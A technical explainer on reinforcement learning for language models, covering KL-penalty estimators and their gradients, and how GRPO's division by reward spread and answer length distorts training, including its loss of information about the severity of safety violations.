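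Tang and Munos checked the theory on a problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the best policies exactly. A policy trained by differentiating k3 converged to the optimum for the KL from the reference. In another test, they removed the reward and started the policy away from the reference model. Differentiating k3 still reduced the KL to the reference, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they differentiated k1, the KL grew, probably because the noise made the parameters drift.

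The difference was harder to find in a language model. Tang and Munos trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems at β = 0.001. For any given KL, the correct gradient and k3's gradient reached about the same reward. They suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the KL between them. These models started far apart, and the correct gradient reduced the KL steadily while k3's made little progress.

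### When a token changes what comes later

So far, we have treated an output as a single choice. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token changes the context for later tokens. Most programs differentiate a separate penalty at each position, which ignores this effect even if they use k2.

Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin a text with "A" or "B" equally often. After "A" they behave identically, and after "B" the KL between their continuations is 1. The KL for whole texts is 0.5, and the policy could reduce it by choosing "A" more often. But the models agree on the first token, so a penalty applied separately to each token has no gradient there. It can only make the policy more like the reference model after "B".

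The complete gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of log(π/ref) over that token and all later ones. Earlier tokens drop out because a token can't affect what came before it. In the imitation experiment, versions that included later tokens reduced the KL faster than the best version without them. Differentiating k3 at each token reduces the KL from the reference at each position in texts that the policy wrote. The KL from the reference for whole texts would need texts that the reference model wrote, so differentiating k3 doesn't give even part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole texts.

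It is less clear whether including later tokens trains a better model. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the sum over later tokens to GRPO and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. With this change, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 63.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 51.3% with the usual penalty in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 41.1% with the change and 46.5% with the usual penalty.

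*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) argues against including later tokens when texts are long and rewards are reliable. Zhang and Ba trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an existing method that penalizes the KL of whole texts, averaged 10.6% across seven datasets, while GRPO, which penalizes each token separately, averaged 31.2%. WARP also uses a reference model that slowly follows the policy, but that doesn't explain its low score, because GRPO with a moving reference model reached 34.8%. Noise may contribute, because the complete gradient weights an early token by a sum over everything after it, which can have thousands of terms.

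### Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

An engineer can put a KL estimate k in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that the software differentiates and tries to reduce. If k is in the reward, the software subtracts it without differentiating it, and training follows k·∇log π(y). If k is in the loss, training follows ∇k. Using the same unbiased estimate in both places gives the complete gradient.

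k1 only needs to be included in the reward, because ∇k averages to zero. Putting it there also accounts for later tokens if the software applies the text's total penalty to every token.

Using k3 only in the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction. Using it in both the reward and the loss gives the gradient of the KL from the policy to the reference, while using it only in the loss gives the gradient of the KL from the reference to the policy. Using it only in the reward therefore gives the first gradient minus the second. When the policy says "yes" 99% of the time and the reference model does so 50% of the time, that difference is 0.045 − 0.490, or −0.445. Because the result is negative, the penalty makes "yes" even more likely.

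In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each update, they sampled five new answers per problem from the current policy and scored each answer against the average of the other four. They then tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems (in-domain) and on college physics, chemistry and biology (out-of-domain).

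| Placement | Average gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong, and can point away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | KL from the reference, token by token | Stable, with lower accuracy |

With k1 in the loss, Llama training was unstable at every β except 0.1. In the Qwen runs that stayed stable, accuracy was similar to training with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the noise the k1 term adds.

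For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average relative gain of 19.06% out of domain and 6.21% in domain. For Llama, the relative gains were 3.65% out of domain and 15.94% in domain. A 19.06% relative gain would raise a score of 40% to about 47.6%. The results don't show that the correct gradient mainly helps a model generalize, because the larger gain was out of domain for Qwen but in domain for Llama.

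The two stable placements differ both in the direction of the KL and in how they treat later tokens, which k1 in the reward accounts for and k3 in the loss ignores. Testing k2 in the loss, which has the correct direction but ignores later tokens, could have separated these effects, but Shah and colleagues left k2 out.

The strength of the penalty may also explain the gap in accuracy. Accuracy fell as β rose, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the model trained with no penalty did best. If k1 in the reward restrains a policy less than k3 in the loss at the same β, the policy trained with k1 could score higher for that reason alone. Tang and Munos compared models at the same KL instead of the same β and found almost no difference. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the KL from the reference lower, while k1 in the reward made the policy's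 outputs less varied. They concluded that neither the KL nor the variety of outputs explained the gap in accuracy.

They also ran a smaller test on Qwen with β = 0.1, using each estimate in both the reward and the loss. Both combinations beat k3 in the loss only. k1 in the reward only was still best in domain, and k3 in both was best out of domain. This is better evidence that the correct gradient helps, because k3 improved once its gradient was complete, though completing it also added the effect of later tokens. All of these tests measured accuracy on mathematics, science and code, not safety.

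The same two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were also stable when the training text came from older copies of the policy. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at β = 0.005, with three levels of delay, on Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss and with k3 in the reward. None of the placements has an unbiased gradient under these conditions, so whether the gradient is unbiased can't explain which ones worked. In a similar test of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, k1 in the reward again gave better accuracy than k3 in the loss.

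The training method also matters. When Yao and colleagues used GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward, all three of their models collapsed. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which also rescales any penalty included in them. The method Shah and colleagues used in their main experiments does not rescale the penalty this way.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. Because such models have no simple probability for each token, the penalty uses an approximate probability for the whole text. Training on Sudoku puzzles was stable with k2, made little progress with k3 and collapsed with k1. Ou and colleagues attribute k3's failure to r, the exponential of a difference that grows with the length of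 the text.

### Correcting the gradient

Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient at each token, but a developer who plots k2 sees a biased value. The training library verl has a construction called k3+, which Yao and colleagues describe:

k3+ = k2 − fixed(k2) + fixed(k3).

Here, fixed(·) marks a number as a constant during differentiation. The k2 terms cancel in the value, leaving k3, but only the first k2 contributes to the gradient. The software can therefore display k3's unbiased value while training with k2's unbiased gradient.

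Zhang and Ba get the same result by multiplying k3 by π(y)/fixed(π(y)). This factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the value, but its derivative is ∇log π(y), which restores the missing term. The restored term, (r − 1 − log r)∇log π(y), and k3's own gradient, (1 − r)∇log π(y), add up to (−log r)∇log π(y), which is k2's gradient on every sample. The corrected estimate therefore keeps k3's low-noise value, but its gradient is as noisy as k2's.

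These corrections assume that the current policy generated the text. If an older copy did, software can multiply each token's estimate by the importance ratio, as Amini and colleagues do. This ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term omits this ratio, and proposed multiplying k3 by it.

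If the software differentiates the ratio along with k3, the correction also restores the missing term, and training reduces the KL from the policy to the reference. If it treats the ratio as a constant, training still reduces the KL from the reference to the policy. Two programs that use "importance-weighted k3" can therefore apply different penalties. Zhang and Ba recommend treating the ratio as a constant and correcting the direction separately.

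*Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a note on a large open model, explains that the model's developers used the importance ratio to make the KL gradient unbiased. They were concerned about tokens that the policy makes much rarer than the reference model does, because k3's gradient on them can grow without limit. In an extreme case, the reference model gives a token a probability of 50%, the older policy gave it 1%, and the current policy gives it one in a million. Differentiating k3 without the ratio multiplies ∇log π by −499,999 each time the token appears, about once in every hundred samples. Including and differentiating the ratio changes that multiplier to about −0.001.

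The correction was one of several changes, so the model's success is weak evidence about its effect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports reasoning scores comparable to GPT-5's and attributes them to a larger computing budget. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to six percentage points on AIME problems over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but their method also changes how training limits large importance ratios and updates the reference model. A ratio for each token also doesn't correct for the earlier tokens having come from the older policy. A ratio for the whole text would, but Shah and colleagues warn that it is very noisy for long texts.

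Zhang and Ba also propose a top-k estimate, which computes the KL exactly for the k most probable tokens and adds a sampled estimate for the rest. Its value is unbiased, but a straightforward version has a biased gradient. The gradients of all the token probabilities sum to zero, but the gradients of the top k alone usually don't. The remainder moves probability from common tokens to rare ones. Zhang and Ba remove it by subtracting a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient equals that remainder.

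Removing that bias did not give the best model. With the moving reference model, the corrected top-k KL to the reference averaged 36.4% on the seven question-answering datasets. When Zhang and Ba put the extra push back, the average rose to 42.5%, probably because the push keeps the policy's outputs varied. The top-k KL from the reference averaged 42.3% without the extra push. Dropping its sampled part, which makes the estimate biased again, only lowered the average to 42.2%.

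### Keeping a model close to one that has passed its tests

If developers have tested the reference model for safety, they may use a KL penalty to keep the trained model from acquiring behaviour that the tests would have caught. How well this works depends on the type of KL. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a developer sets β to 0.2 because the formula for the best policy implies that no output can become more than about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the software differentiates k3, the best policy can raise an output's probability from one in a million to 80%, making it 800,000 times as likely. If the software differentiates k1, the penalty does not restrain the model on average, whatever the value of β.

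The accidental penalty from k3 still pulls the policy towards the reference model. Both divergences are zero only when the models are identical, and their gradients are nearly equal when the models are close. k3 in the loss was also stable in every setting that Shah and colleagues report. The accidental penalty is better than the intended one at preserving what the reference model often does, which could include refusing dangerous requests or adding warnings, but it is worse at preventing the policy from making a rare behaviour common.

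There is also no good evidence that one direction of the KL always trains a more capable model. Zhang and Ba generally got better results with the KL from the reference, unless they added the push towards rare tokens. Yao and colleagues got better results with the KL to the reference on a small Qwen3 model. A developer could reasonably choose either direction, but the software should then apply that choice, which is why Tang and Munos regard the accidental reversal as a bug.

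A chart of k3 can show some of the changes that the penalty fails to prevent. Suppose the tested reference model does something harmful in one text in a million, and the trained model does it in one text in ten. The KL to the reference must then be at least 1.06, while the KL from the reference could be as low as 0.105. If the reference model did it only once in a billion texts, the first minimum would rise to 1.75 and the second would stay at 0.105. Because k3's value estimates the KL to the reference, the chart would show the larger figure even while k3's gradient reduced the KL from the reference. That figure could still be hard to notice, since the film-review model that Amini and colleagues trained had a KL of 6.76 after learning only to write positive reviews.

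## Dividing rewards by their spread

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, and the reward decides in which direction. GRPO rescales that reward before using it. For each answer in a group of G answers to the same prompt, where G is often 8 or 16, it computes:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

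GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline. PPO, an older method, usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the group instead saves the memory a critic would need.

A baseline should not depend on the output it is applied to, but the group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this does little harm. Subtracting the mean reward of the other answers, a method called leave-one-out, is unbiased, and subtracting the full mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times that result, where G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the average update is 7/8 of the correct size for every prompt, and a slightly higher learning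 rate compensates for this.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages stay the same if a developer multiplies every reward by the same positive number (Hou, 2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*). A developer can therefore change from a 0–1 score to a 0–100 score without retuning the learning rate. But the size of a reward sometimes carries information, and the division removes that too.

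### A mild violation and a severe one get the same advantage

Suppose a developer gives safe answers a reward of 0, mild violations −1 and severe violations −100. One group of eight answers has seven safe answers and one mild violation. A second group is the same except that its violation is severe.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the violation | Advantage of each safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
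| One mild violation (−1) | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| One severe violation (−100) | −12.5 | 33.1 | −2.65 | 0.38 |

Making the penalty 100 times larger also makes the standard deviation 100 times larger, so the two cancel. A single answer that differs from the rest of its group always has an advantage of √(G − 1) or −√(G − 1), however large the difference is. (Some programs use the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1. The violation then gets −2.47 in both groups.)

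Severity still has an effect if a group contains both kinds of violation. With six safe answers, one severe violation and one mild one, the severe violation gets −2.65, the mild one 0.35 and each safe answer 0.38. But the mild violation is only 0.03 below a safe answer, compared with 3.02 when it was the only violation. Such groups are also uncommon. If 1% of answers are violations, more than 96% of the groups with a violation have only one.

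A developer who raised a penalty from −1 to −100 after a serious incident would therefore change almost nothing about training on those prompts. But at a violation rate of 1%, the average reward would fall from −0.01 to −1, so the developer could think that training now discouraged violations much more strongly.

One alternative is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning software usually normalizes advantages over a batch. If the batch consists of the two groups in the table, the mild violation gets an advantage of −0.04 and the severe one −3.74, which preserves the ratio of 100. But one extreme reward now shrinks every other advantage in the batch. Developers can limit this with a fixed cap on rewards, though the cap introduces its own bias.

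### What the policy optimizes after the division

For rewards of 1 and 0, the effect of the division on the objective has a simple formula. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. With only the mean subtracted, the average update is proportional to ∇p, so training raises the average success rate. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it changes the average update to

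∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2·arcsin√p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. GRPO with large groups therefore maximizes the average of 2·arcsin√p over prompts instead of the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result. Statisticians have long applied the same function to proportions because the transformed values have roughly the same sampling variance at every p.

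The derivative is also the weight that training gives to a small improvement on a prompt. The last column below uses Davis and Recht's exact formula for smaller groups.

| Success rate p | Weight with no division | Weight in large groups | Weight in groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. In large groups, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about five times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%, but in groups of eight it counts only 1.4 times as much. When successes are rare, a group that contains any success usually contains exactly one, and that success has an advantage of √7, or 2.65. The weight can't exceed 2.65 however hard the prompt is.

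The weights are symmetric, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.99 gets the same weight as one with a success rate of 0.01. If a "success" is a safe answer, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the policy rarely misbehaves. It therefore strengthens training against rare violations, regardless of their severity.

Hard prompts can get a higher weight without dominating the update. Bay and Yearick prove that, with the division, a group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average ∇log π of its right answers and that of its wrong ones. Without the division, the variance replaces the standard deviation. Either way, the multiplier is largest for a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. It is 1.5 times as large as for a group with one right answer in eight when the rewards are divided, and 2.3 times as large when they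 aren't.

Bay and Yearick examined the effect on real problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They looked at very hard problems, which the model solved less than 10% of the time, and very easy ones, which it solved more than 90% of the time. In large groups, dividing by the spread would raise these problems' combined share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

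Davis and Recht point out that 2·arcsin√p rises whenever p does, so both are highest when p is 1 on every prompt. If the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly and training finds the best policy, maximizing either one gives the same result. Otherwise, the reweighting can affect the final policy. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transformation to p itself.

Real training stops earlier, and improving on one prompt can make another worse, so the weights can influence which prompts improve. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from larger updates. The standard deviation of 0–1 rewards is at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the developer lowers the learning rate. Each simulated prompt also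 had its own parameter, so improving on one could not make another worse.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

The original version of GRPO also divides each token's advantage by the length of the answer, because it averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers.

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000. The push against each token is 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training suppresses the long answer a tenth as strongly even though it is just as wrong. Among right answers, the short ones get the stronger push, so the policy learns to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

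Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias affected how people interpreted DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and check its own work. Some of the growth may have come from the weaker penalty on long wrong answers.

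Their fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each answer's length. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

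The length bias occurs in PPO code as well as in GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL and verl, and found that all five do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant.

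### Overconfident forecasts

With right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts but not which answer is best. When the reward depends partly on chance, the division also changes which answer is best. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast the probability of an event, such as the result of an experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

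To see what goes wrong, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half of a group's forecasts are 60%, half are 80%, and all are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Reward for 60% | Reward for 80% | Advantage of 80%, mean subtracted | Advantage of 80%, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.51 | −0.22 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.92 | −1.61 | −0.35 | −1 |
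| Average | −0.63 | −0.64 | −0.003 | 0.4 |

Before the division, the two forecasts are nearly tied, because the bolder one wins more often but loses by more when it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and every loss the same size, which gives the bolder forecast a clear advantage. In the same way, 90% then beats 80%, and 99% beats 90%. As in the severity problem, information is lost, in this case how badly a confident forecast failed.

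Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen probability of a "yes". The model could forecast any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Training with GRPO moved its forecasts to 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and to 99% for every category above 50%. They then used results from real CRISPR experiments to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect the activity of other genes in a cell.

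The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 50%.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
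| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division by the spread of rewards from GRPO reduced the calibration error on the gene data by almost 90%. The comparison is unusually clean because the two versions of GRPO were otherwise the same and the artificial data had known probabilities. A developer who checked only accuracy would have found no fault in the models trained with the division, but anyone relying on their forecasts would have treated many uncertain results as almost certain.

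### Whether the group mean is a biased baseline

Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out both still subtract a mean, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this step is biased too. The paper considers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since the other groups produce no update.

If a prompt has a success rate of 0.1 and answers are sampled in groups of eight, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Those groups produce no update. All eight are right only about once in 100 million groups, so the average success rate in the groups that do produce an update is 0.1/0.57, or 0.176. Their baseline is therefore 0.076 too high on average, and their advantages are too low by the same amount. The baseline is too high in every such group, because a single right answer makes the mean 0.125. On easy prompts, the error has the opposite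 sign. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy may therefore learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

The numbers are correct, but they don't bias the average update. With the mean subtracted, the average update is 1.54 times ∇p in the mixed groups, which make up 57% of the total, and zero in the other 43%. The average over all groups is therefore 0.57 × 1.54, or about 7/8, of ∇p. The factor is 7/8 at any other success rate too, so hard prompts aren't scaled down relative to easy ones.

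The advantages of individual answers follow the same pattern:

| | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

As Yang and colleagues say, right answers get too little credit, but only by the usual factor of 7/8. Wrong answers get too much blame in mixed groups and none in all-wrong groups, which again averages to 7/8 of the true value. The estimates within mixed groups have a value bias, but the gradient is off only by a constant factor. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased over all groups and that their result applies only after selecting the mixed ones.

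The selection can matter if software replaces the groups it discards. At a group size of eight, about 44% of the groups sampled from Big-Math's problems would contain only right answers or only wrong ones, according to Bay and Yearick. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. If the replacements are new prompts drawn at random, hard prompts pass the filter less often but get larger updates when they do, and the two effects cancel. If the software instead keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the prompt's weight is multiplied by 1.76 at a success rate of 0.1 and by 13 at 0.01. Training then favours hard prompts, which is the opposite of the problem Yang and colleagues describe.

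They also propose a correction that keeps a running estimate of the policy's ability and gives more weight to prompts that are hard for it. Adding the correction to GRPO and several variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the mean-subtracted update had no shortfall on hard prompts to correct, the improvement more likely came from favouring those prompts. In that case, the correction would have helped by adding a useful bias rather than by removing one.

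### How much the division changes accuracy

Dividing by the standard deviation may hardly affect accuracy in ordinary mathematics training. Hou trained OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems for 80 steps, using groups of eight answers. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO that differed only in their random seeds reached 52.9% and 54.4%. Two runs of the same method could differ by as much as 1.8 points, so Dr. GRPO's advantage was no larger than the noise.

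Group size may explain this. In groups of eight, the weight on a prompt lies between 1.86 and 2.65 at every success rate, so the division could do little to change which prompts the model learned from. Hou's rewards were also only right or wrong, so there was no information about severity to lose, and the tasks did not involve forecasting chance outcomes. The result is good evidence that the reweighting of prompts is mild in small groups, but it provides little evidence about the settings where the division does the most damage.

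To test whether training can cope with an unreliable grader, Hou also reversed 10% of the grader's verdicts at random. The two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from a perfect grader. Random reversals shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by a fifth, and Hou argues that GRPO's division cancels this reduction exactly.

However, the division does not undo the shrinkage, because it uses the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is still 0.5, and in large groups the average push is 20% weaker. At a success rate of 0.01, the false "right" verdicts raise the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.31, and the push is 74% weaker. An unreliable grader therefore removes most of the extra weight the division would have given very hard prompts. Training probably held up because random errors average out over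 many answers, as Hou also suggests, and because the optimizer adjusts for an overall change in gradient size.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the group mean is safe only if an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in its group. Some newer rewards do depend on them. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might reward an answer for differing from the others or penalize it for repeating one. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean then changes the objective, even without dividing by the standard deviation.

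In the simplest case, each prompt has two answers, and both get the bonus if they differ. The bonus raises each reward and the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. Two different good answers therefore get zero advantage, the same as two copies of one good answer.

In larger groups, part of the bonus remains. An answer that differs from the others earns a bonus and also raises their rewards. To maximize the group's average reward, training should credit the answer for both effects. GRPO credits it for the first but penalizes it for the second, because higher rewards for the others raise the baseline. In a group of K answers, the second effect has a weight of −1/(K − 1) instead of 1. The bonus therefore keeps a third of its intended strength with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and never reaches one half. Using no baseline would keep exactly one half,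 but with more noise.

Gao and colleagues also study a reward that is meant to make a policy's answers match a target distribution, such as the range of opinions in a population. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". Their formula gives the following shares of "yes" after training:

| Answers per prompt | GRPO's share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
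| Very many | 70% |

No group size gives the intended 60%. Gao and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. With two answers per question, GRPO trained the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. During training, the squared error between the model's answers and the human ones rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

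Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward. This gives an unbiased gradient, and it lowered the error to 0.08. If the bonus is symmetric, such as one for every pair of different answers, a developer could instead keep GRPO and multiply the bonus by 3 for groups of four answers or by 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because GRPO removes the bonus. A multiplier also generally fails when the bonus depends on each answer's quality, as it does in some published methods.

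Dr. GRPO has the same problem because it also subtracts the group mean. It is unbiased for ordinary rewards, but a developer who chose it for that reason and later added a diversity bonus would be training on a different objective from the one in the code.

### Normalizing several rewards at once

Developers often combine several rewards, such as those for being right, using the required format and keeping answers short. They usually add the rewards up and normalize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing, the second gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. If one answer earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, their totals are equal and both advantages are zero.

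GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, so the rewards effectively have the same spread when it adds them. It then rescales the sums over the whole batch. Whether equal spread is an improvement depends on what the rewards mean, for example when one is a helpfulness score and another is a safety penalty.

In the first group, eight answers have helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 8, and the answer that scores 8 breaks a safety rule. In the second group, seven safe answers score 8.0 and one unsafe answer scores 8.1. The table gives the unsafe answer's advantage in each group before GDPO's batch rescaling, which does not change the advantage's sign if the batch mean is zero.

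| Group and penalty | Total, mean subtracted only | Total, normalized (GRPO) | Each reward normalized, then added (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scores, penalty −1 | 2.1 | 1.38 | −0.91 |
| Varied scores, penalty −100 | −84.5 | −2.64 | −0.91 |
| Nearly equal scores, penalty −1 | −0.8 | −2.65 | 0 |
| Nearly equal scores, penalty −100 | −87.4 | −2.65 | 0 |

In the first row, GRPO encourages the violation because a penalty of 1 is small compared with the differences in helpfulness. GDPO discourages the violation, but it also enlarges differences that may be only noise. In the last two rows, a lead of 0.1 in helpfulness becomes an advantage of 2.65 and exactly cancels the safety penalty, whether that penalty is 1 or 100, because GDPO's division removes information about severity in every group. Only the column without any division preserves severity.

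GRPO has the opposite problem when a penalty is large. In the second row, a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 6 has an advantage only 0.13 higher than a safe answer with a score of 2. Without the violation's penalty, the difference would be 2.3. The policy therefore learns almost nothing about helpfulness from a group that contains a single severe violation.

The published tests of GDPO cover tools, mathematics and code, not safety. In one, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. The results are averages over five runs:

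| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

This is the strongest evidence here in favour of dividing, because the model never learned the format without it. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so a group whose answers differed only in format produced a small update unless the division enlarged it. A developer could also enlarge the format reward directly, without dividing.

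Normalizing the rewards makes them harder to balance by hand. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

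Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same idea would help in the safety example. If an answer that breaks a safety rule gets no credit for helpfulness, its advantage under GDPO is −4.65 in the first group and −5.29 in the second, so being slightly more helpful can no longer cancel the penalty. A mild violation and a severe one would still get the same advantage.

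## Capping rewards and setting negative losses to zero

When GRPO divides rewards by their spread, it loses information about severity as a side effect. Capping rewards removes this information deliberately, by replacing every reward beyond a limit with the limit. Some methods for training classifiers instead use a floor, setting part of the loss to zero whenever its estimate is negative. Both techniques introduce bias, and both have defenders who argue that the bias improves training.

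### Clipped scores in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned seven Atari games with the same settings, although the games keep score on very different scales. During training, the software replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This kept the updates to a similar size in every game, so one learning rate could work for all of them. The paper acknowledges that the agent therefore cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. Later agents clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, with much the same effect. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 then look identical to the agent.

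van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, objected that clipping changes the game. An agent with clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but the clipped agent gets the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet.

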